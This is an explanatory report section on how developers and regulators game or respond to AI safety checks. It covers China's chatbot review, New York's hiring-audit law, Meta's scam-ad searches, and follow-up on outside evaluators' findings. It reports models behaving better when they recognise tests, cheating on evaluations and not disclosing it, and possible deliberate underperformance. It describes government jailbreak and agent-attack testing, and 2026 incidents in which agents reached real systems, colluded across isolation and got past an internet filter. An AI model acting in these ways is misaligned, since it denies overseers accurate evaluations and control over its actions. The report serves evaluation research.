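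The researchers set the method to flag 10% of ordinary models, so a flag does not prove that a model is selectively cautious. If five models in 100 were selectively cautious, the method would flag nearly all of them along with nine or ten ordinary models, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be ordinary. The baseline was the same models' ordinary answers to the same test, so the experiment did not compare tested models with models in real use. The researchers also warn that a model that varied its behaviour more cleverly might be harder to detect.

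In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 conversations and tasks. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. This measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, and they may not consider the question otherwise.

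Developers more often report how frequently a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model did this in about 13% of conversations in an automated test of its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no evidence of misalignment in early testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were increasingly learning when they were being evaluated.

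The rates at which models mention being tested are hard to compare across developers, because one developer's test scenarios may look more artificial than another's. They are also lower limits on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it. A model with a high rate can still have an accurate score if it behaves the same way outside tests.

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to secretly break rules or hide information. After training, o3's rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to strengthen or weaken that belief. The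 models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the tests, but the researchers could not determine how much.

Models can also distort a test of ability by cheating. The US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model could be expected to recognise this, because the score no longer measures the intended skill. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that models did not reliably disclose it when asked.

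A model that cheats successfully on a test of dangerous capability looks more dangerous than it is. A developer seeking a reassuring result would want the model to look less dangerous, so such cheating is poor evidence that the developer gamed the test. Deliberate underperformance by the model would suit that developer better because it would hide danger, but a model could in principle also do this without the developer's knowledge.

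### What a gap reveals about the developer

If a model scores lower on new questions of equal difficulty, its old score overstated what it could do or how safely it behaved. The developer may have trained on the test deliberately, included the questions in its training data by accident, or picked a version of the model that happened to do well, and the lower score does not show which.

Comparing companies can help explain why models do better on known questions than on new ones. If models from every developer have memorised the same public problems, the problems most likely came from text that all the developers collected. If only one company's models do worse on new questions, as happened with some families on GSM1k, something in that company's data or methods is probably responsible, though it could still be an accident.

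Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic to look for signs that either company had prepared its models for particular questions. When models had the same overall tendency to refuse, the two companies' models differed on a handful of requests. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models separately for each kind of request. This suggests that the companies' models have different strengths, and gives little sign of preparation for particular questions. With so few models, the comparison could easily miss preparation that affected only some of them.

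Test scores alone cannot establish a developer's motive. In the Llama 4 case, Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the ranked model's name, which suggests that it did not mean to conceal everything. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own company, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was in a position to hear about such decisions, but he was also in open dispute with the company's leadership. Records of which versions Meta tested, who chose among them and what they expected the public to believe would be stronger evidence than the label or LeCun's recollection.

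## Cases of companies preparing for an outside check

Official documents, interviews and leaked files sometimes show how a company prepared for an outside check. The fullest record for AI comes from China, where a public chatbot must pass a state safety review before launch. Employers in New York faced a looser check on their hiring software, and regulators searched Meta's advertisements for scams.

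### How China tests chatbots before launch

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Before launch, any service that could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 439 generative AI services by 30 June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

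A Chinese national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out how to test a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which all have to pass the review, helped draft the standard.

It lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, such as separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

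The developer builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. It also writes three sets of test questions, updates them every month and tests the model on random samples from each.

| Check | Smallest question set | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
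| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the check on questions it should refuse but fail the one on questions it should answer. The latter set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't simply block every sensitive subject. The CAC had already capped refusals in its own tests by 2024, to stop chatbots from evading all political topics, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*

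The 2,000 general questions need to include only 50 on each political or discrimination risk. A model could therefore give unacceptable answers to all 150 questions on three of those risks and still pass the 90% mark, scoring about 92.5% if it handled the rest well.

Developers also assess their own models at this stage. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the 2024 draft, notes that developers could run all the required tests themselves or choose an agency to run them. The final standard suggests that developers collect questions that elicit risky output, use them to improve the model and then test it again. Its testing rules don't require developers to keep these questions separate from the scored ones, so a model may be tested on questions it has already trained on.

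The government then runs its own tests. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process in its early days. The company gives provincial officials test accounts. If the officials dislike the model's behaviour, the company retrains it and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, because it could adjust its model and reapply. But some companies could spend a long time in that cycle.

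Companies don't know exactly what the officials will ask. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that "it takes a bit of guessing and adjusting", according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The employee said a team from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had audited the company in its conference room. The company failed without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

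This uncertainty gives companies a reason to prepare for more than the published minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 general questions and aim for a refusal rate of at least 97% on the forbidden ones. According to Bit Wise, NetEase said provincial officials often expected higher scores than the draft standard required. The Wall Street Journal reported higher figures in July 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). The newspaper's sources said the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the model's answers were safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that it would decline to answer.

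### Agencies that help companies pass

In December 2025 the Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that preparing for the test was so daunting that an industry of specialised agencies had emerged to help. It compared their work to coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quotes the passage but confuses two of the checks by treating the 2,000 general questions as the ones a chatbot must refuse.

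A writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk contacted several such agencies through the shopping site Taobao, posing as a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's models. *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports quotes of ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One agency offered to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the CAC to take about four months to review them. It promised a full refund if the filing failed.

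That agency sold more help with paperwork than with passing the tests, and left the start-up to improve the model. This could limit displacement, because the start-up's engineers would not have to write a long safety report. But the start-up's staff may also have learned little from the assessment. ChinaTalk spoke to sellers but not to their customers, so its reporting does not show which happened more often.

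The refund gives the agency a reason to get the filing accepted, whether or not the model becomes safer. The conflict of interest is smaller than in Gujarat, where factories paid the auditors who judged them, because a Chinese agency can prepare the documents but officials decide whether the service may launch. Larger safety firms also offer other services. RealAI, for example, sells monitoring after launch and attempts to break a model's safeguards.

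Passing can also help a company get financial support. Many local governments offer subsidies or cheap computing power only to companies with a registered model, although registration does not guarantee support. For a start-up that gets it, the agency's fee may be worth paying even if few people use the chatbot.

Some companies may go beyond relying on an agency and deceive regulators. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies could use training data that broke the rules and hide it. This claim is not evidence of how often that happens. CSET also considers it unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

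### How Chinese models answer political questions

The test is mainly meant to control what chatbots tell the public, so one way to judge it is to ask the chatbots questions from outside the developers' own sets. Pan and Xu did this in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in most cases 100 times each. The topics came from censored social media posts, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

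When Pan and Xu asked the questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Some answers were wrong in ways that protected the government. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. But BaiChuan, which refused most often, had an inaccuracy rate of only about 8%. Errors can also come from a lack of training data, so a false answer is not always censorship.

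The limit on refusals could make false or evasive answers more attractive to developers, because a chatbot that changes the subject has not refused. Pan and Xu did not test this. The standard also requires developers to improve accuracy, but it sets no numerical pass mark for accuracy as it does for refusals.

Pan and Xu considered two other explanations for the gap between Chinese and American models. One was training data, since Chinese text contains more official views and fewer accounts of protests. If this explained the whole gap, asking in English should have removed most of it. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

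The other explanation was that Chinese developers had fewer resources or different customers. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu conclude that both explanations may contribute but cannot account for the whole gap.

American models are also subject to official influence. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature which found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered AI training data and could affect how models answered questions about China. In the study, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The American models in Pan and Xu's study are therefore an imperfect example of AI without Chinese censorship.

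### Why the comparison cannot isolate the test

Even if government rules caused the entire gap, the pre-launch test is only one of those rules. A Chinese company can face fines or closure for what its chatbot tells the public after launch, so it would have reason to censor the chatbot even without a test. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, during which companies tightened their filters. Pan and Xu cannot separate the test's effect from the effects of these other pressures, and they caution that their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

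The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far fewer questions than the three later Chinese models. The American models showed little change over the same period. This hints that the rules led to more refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain why it was less censored.

Comparing versions from a single company avoids that problem, but in DeepSeek's case both versions came out after the 2023 rules took effect. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model answered a question about territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail in early 2025. Four months later, an updated version revealed less and defended China's official position more firmly. The introduction of the rules cannot explain this change, because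 they were already in force.

A more informative test would compare the version a company first submitted with the one the CAC accepted. Asking both the same new questions would show what changed during the review, although the company might have already censored the first version in anticipation. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

Companies also make some changes outside the model itself. In *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Woo (2025) reported that much of the censorship in Chinese models disappeared when American researchers ran the models on their own computers. This suggests that companies add much of it after training, for example with software that replaces forbidden answers.

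This resembles the filter that Tarn put in front of the copy it sent to the institute. But if a Chinese company keeps the filter on for its public service, it has not deceived the officials, because they have tested what Chinese users get. The test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when somebody downloads it without the filter. The standard partly addresses this by applying the 90% pass mark to the model's output before any further processing, but officials who test through an account may see only the filtered answers.

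### What the Chinese test leaves out

A chatbot can pass the test and still be dangerous, because the list of 31 risks has no category for helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping human control. A technical document from February 2024 had told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help create such weapons. Bit Wise noted that the draft standard that followed dropped this passage.

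ChinaTalk found a similar gap in enforcement. The CAC rarely emphasised catastrophic misuse or models that pursue the wrong goals, and had reacted little when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of these risks. A company that devoted its safety staff to the CAC's test could therefore neglect these risks without harming its chances of approval. This would be displacement only if the staff would otherwise have worked on these risks, which the filings cannot show.

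The test may still have made chatbots safer in other respects. Researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots were often safer than American ones by some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower risk of steering people towards self-harm. The standard lists violence, pornography and harm to a person's physical or mental health. But the researchers were comparing chatbots from different countries, so their evidence has the same weakness as Pan and Xu's.

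Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Woo that Chinese chatbots could also be easier to trick when users wrote in English. A user might trick one by asking for bomb-making instructions for a scene in an action film, for example. The question sets in the draft standard did not require developers to try such tricks, so a model could score well by recognising direct requests. Other parts of the final standard tell developers to monitor for malicious inputs after launch, but assessors check this mainly by reading documents.

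### Employers who decide whether New York's audit law applies

Companies can more easily avoid the check required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. But publishing it could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim.

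Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates for *Null Compliance*. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which a common rule of thumb in American employment law treats as not suggesting discrimination.

The missing reports do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others could have decided that their tools were exempt. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose software scores every applicant can conclude that it needs no audit if managers give the score the same weight as an interview, even if the score affects thousands of decisions.

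An outsider cannot check that conclusion without knowing how managers use the score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that an employer was breaking the law or that the law did not apply. Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies may also explain why the published ratios looked so good. An employer that receives a bad audit has a reason to reconsider whether its tool is covered, or to stop using it, before publishing anything.

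Interviews with people who worked under the law support this account. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues found that after industry lobbying, the definition of a covered tool became so narrow that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors who got work struggled to obtain data from employers and tool vendors. Interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

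Enforcement did little to discourage avoidance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants are unlikely to complain because many don't know that software has scored them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

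The law made public some audit results that might otherwise have stayed private. But those results come from employers that accepted that the law applied to them and published their audits, so they are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

### Scam advertisements that regulators could find

Meta's response to scrutiny of scam advertisements shows how a company can act when it knows where regulators will look, although the case concerns an advertising platform rather than an AI safety test. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Japanese regulators were unhappy about the scams, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it revenue.

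Meta runs a public, searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms, and its staff thought regulators were using it to judge how well the company was controlling scams. According to documents reported by Reuters, the staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were using to search for scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as managing how common scams appeared to be, and Meta later included the method in a plan for dealing with regulators in other countries.

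Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading. He told Reuters that deleting a scam from the library also removed it from Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer for users to see.

Stone's argument is correct for each advertisement Meta deleted, but it doesn't justify a regulator in concluding from a clean search that few scams remain. Suppose there are 1,000 scams on the platform and the regulator's usual searches reveal 100 of them. If Meta deletes those 100, users are safer, but the searches now show no scams while 900 remain. The searches would accurately measure the fall in scams only if Meta removed scams at the same rate whether or not those searches could find them. Meta also ran a broader campaign against scams in Japan, so the real fall may have been larger than the 10% in this example.

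### Passing, altering or avoiding the check

China's test appears to have changed the product more than the other two checks. Companies had to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public, and officials could keep sending the model back. A company could still reduce its exposure to the test by selling to businesses or launching abroad first, as Bit Wise suggested. Employers in New York could avoid an audit without leaving the market or giving up their software, because the audit requirement depended on how they described the software's role in a decision.

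Secrecy would have helped in only some of these cases. Meta could prepare for the regulators' searches because it could see which words people typed into its library. Searches through a database outside its control would have been harder to anticipate. Hiding the audit formula in New York would have achieved little while employers could still decide the law did not apply to them. Officials already keep their questions for Chinese chatbots secret, but that does not help with dangers they never ask about.

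## What developers did after outside evaluators reported a risk

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until the company changes it. Most evaluators of frontier models have no such power. They report what they find, and the developer decides whether to fix it, dispute it or do nothing.

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler found publicly documented responses from developers to about one in seven of the significant risks that outsiders had reported. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026.

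### How the researchers counted responses

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

The researchers counted a finding only if it was adverse, rested on empirical evidence and concerned a model or developer they could identify. It also had to describe a possible hazard of a kind that frontier developers recognise in their published safety policies. This last requirement makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the finding as only an outsider's concern, although a hazard in one company's policy may be missing from another's.

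That left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a "specific and proportionate" response that the company had publicly documented.

| Stage of the count | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings that the researchers could track | 211 | 19% |
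| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a documented company response | 25 | 14% |

To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to explicitly attribute it to the evaluator's report. Suppose an evaluator reports that Tarn's model helps with one kind of cyberattack. If Tarn writes in its next system card that it retrained the model because of the report, that should count. A statement that Tarn "continues to improve its cyber safeguards" is too vague. Retraining also wouldn't count if Tarn described it without mentioning the report, because the attribution would be missing, or if Tarn published nothing about it, because there would be no document to find.

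The Belfer Center researchers also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action. Unlike Gujarat's dirtiest factories, a developer that ignored a finding therefore had little reason to expect a legal order.

### What the 86% figure can and cannot support

The remaining 154 findings, or 86%, had no response that met the definition. The count treats a private or uncredited repair the same as no repair, so the share of risks that developers ignored may be lower than 86%. The true response rate would be about 35% if developers had quietly dealt with a quarter of the 154, and 57% if they had dealt with half.

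Developers have reasons not to disclose repairs. Describing a repair in detail could help attackers find similar faults, and would mean admitting that the product had been unsafe. A large update may also fix many problems without anyone recording which report prompted which change. But crediting a government institute with helping to fix a fault is good publicity, so companies have some reason to announce repairs they are proud of.

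Ordinary disagreements about how to code responses would matter much less than private fixes. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement, but even if the researchers had wrongly rejected ten responses, the documented rate would be only about 20%. Timing may also have lowered the rate a little, because a finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study appeared, and retraining a model can take longer than that.

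The overall rate does not show which companies respond, or to which evaluators. Two developers that each responded to one finding in seven could produce the same overall rate as one that responded often and another that never did. Findings also vary in importance, and several may concern the same weakness, so one good repair could resolve more than one finding.

Other errors can make outside evaluations look more effective than they were. A company might credit an evaluator for a change that its own staff had already planned, or fix only the example in the report. An outside test therefore may not have made a model safer in all 25 cases with a documented response.

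Companies also control much of the record that researchers would search for their responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent, with system cards often mentioning evaluators only in general terms. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them internally.

Contracts can keep findings out of the record too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. Assessors must submit publications to OpenAI for written approval, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and accuracy, and payment never depends on the results. Even so, outsiders cannot count findings that never become public, whether or not the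 developer fixed the problem.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish the report without their approval. But the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

The Belfer Center study allows for these limits, concluding that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently and in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is a strong criticism of developers' accountability, because governments and buyers can't rely on repairs they can't check, but it is weaker evidence about how many repairs developers made.

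### How companies replied to a covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026 and released the results on the day the Belfer Center published its study. The companies' replies show why a response can be hard to classify.

GAO's investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), each chatbot refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but the investigators got usable information from all four in less than 12 hours of testing each. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. It withheld its methods and did not say which chatbot produced which results.

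All four companies answered in writing. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened its safeguards since the tests, and that Anthropic described protections it had added afterwards. Google said the tests had used earlier models and that its safeguards were improving. These changes may be real and useful, but the tests did not necessarily prompt them.

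OpenAI offered more specific evidence. It gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses GAO had reviewed, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. The report includes no outside verification of this result.

Replaying old requests is also an easier test than the one GAO ran, because the investigators tried something else when the chatbot refused, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI's replay suggests that the investigators' original requests would have been less successful against the new model, but it doesn't show whether that model would have withstood 12 hours of new attempts.

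The companies also disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic questioned whether its chatbot had offered any advantage over an internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI argued that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from the investigators' own research. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the companies. A developer that thinks a finding is mistaken may reasonably decline to change its model, but someone counting only mitigations would record this as no response.

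### Fixes after British and American government tests

On the same day in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of repairs they had made after tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre then called CAISI.

In July 2025 CAISI's team examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the team found two new security vulnerabilities, which seemed harmless at first because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with a technique for misleading the AI model, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

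The repair was quick and valuable, but narrow. Closing one route into a product gives little evidence of how many similar routes remain, and OpenAI does not report that CAISI tried again on the repaired version.

The British work was broader because it went through repeated rounds. From May 2025, the AI Security Institute tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological harm. OpenAI strengthened them, and the Institute tried again. Staff from the two organisations met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. The Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

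OpenAI says it improved its monitoring against a set of "universal jailbreaks" found by the Institute, which are attacks that defeat the safeguards on many different requests. It measured the improvement on the same set. This alone would be weak evidence, because a system improved against known attacks may still fail against new ones. The Institute keeps its practice tasks separate from its scored ones for the same reason. But the Institute also kept looking for new attacks. OpenAI says that by the end, finding one that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary user banned. It also reports that the Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

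The public had been less exposed than one would think from the number of reports. OpenAI had given the testers unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and access to the internal reasoning of its monitoring programs. It had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Criminals would have had none of this help, so some of the faults would have been much harder for them to find.

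Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it patched weaknesses that let hidden instructions get past its classifiers. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability.

This is the clearest case in the public record of a developer doing more than fixing the reported fault, but the same account shows that the problem remained. Late in the collaboration, the government testers built an automated system that refined a weak attack into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

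The two companies' accounts can't show what would have happened without the governments' help, because there was no similar company that went untested to compare them with. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and some of that work might have uncovered the same faults later. The evidence that outside testing made a difference is stronger for the attack on ChatGPT Agent, because CAISI's team combined ordinary computer security with knowledge of AI models, and OpenAI had released the product with the fault still in it.

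All the published accounts come from organisations that took part. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' posts for details, as does the British institute, UK AISI. The government agencies had enough access to know whether the claims were true, and nothing suggests they were false. But both sides had chosen the collaborations, wanted them to continue and were presenting them as successes. These cases show that developers can respond quickly and sometimes thoroughly, but they don't show that developers usually respond this way.

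### A review that changed a risk study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot add safeguards to every copy, and users can retrain the model to remove existing ones. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether it would reach the "High" level of biological or cyber capability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method.

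METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI set the terms, which required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk and better ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, and to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the terms also invited suggestions for reducing the risk, but the final version did not. The table gives METR's own count of what OpenAI did.

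| Subject of the recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's dangerous capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. One recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the experts, so its result could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. An older version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added training examples that resembled the test, so that a poor score would not just reflect a lack of practice.

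OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes another test the company added as part of this work. Scientists wrote questions about 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, which reduced the risk that models had seen the procedures in training. No model scored as high as the 80th-percentile expert.

The model card also lists three recommendations that OpenAI declined, with reasons. One reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for high capability because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. OpenAI also declined to rerun all its tests with a more demanding method, which takes the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. The third proposal was a comparison, adjusted for refusals, with OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI thought it would reveal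 little because those models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks in its tests.

These are reasonable grounds for disagreement, and a developer that accepted every outside suggestion would not necessarily be safer. Publishing the reasons lets readers judge them. But according to METR, OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, leaving eight, and the model card explains only three refusals across all the reviewers. Some entries in the card may combine several recommendations, and OpenAI gave METR its reasons directly.

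METR's count of eight is one lower than OpenAI's. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable. OpenAI's model card lists these criteria among the points OpenAI had clarified. METR, working from the same documents, considered the request only partly met, because OpenAI had said its decision was "holistic" but had not published the scores that would lead to it. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but did not disclose them.

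The review improved OpenAI's evidence about the model, but there is no sign that it made the model safer or changed the decision to release it. The review was still useful because a better study could have revealed a danger serious enough to stop the release, but OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the High level.

METR had included a comparison of OpenAI's early draft with the final study for the disputed criteria, which would have shown more exactly what the reviewers changed. OpenAI asked METR to remove it because drafts were confidential. METR agreed, and says its conclusions stayed the same.

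### How the incidents of 2026 changed testing

Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traced the incidents, the earliest of which was in April, to misconfigured evaluations. The models were supposed to attack practice targets but reached real ones.

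Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, a week before it disclosed the incidents, and later resumed the evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR.

The halt was a direct response to a risk, and it reduced the chance of another break-in while it lasted. It also suspended an outside source of information about the ability that had caused the trouble. The halt changed the conditions of testing, which would not by itself make a model less likely to attack the wrong target. Other outside work continued, and METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it conducted in partnership with Anthropic and published on 22 September.

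In a larger incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

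OpenAI made its best-documented changes before METR's report appeared. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, two days after METR published. OpenAI may have learned of METR's findings earlier, or waited for the report before starting the run. But it had known since 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for a break-in at another company, which would have given it strong reason to act even without METR's investigation.

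The changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The incident suggests that the earlier repairs had not solved the general problem of keeping agents within their permitted limits. It doesn't prove that those repairs had failed, because it happened in training rather than in a cyber evaluation.

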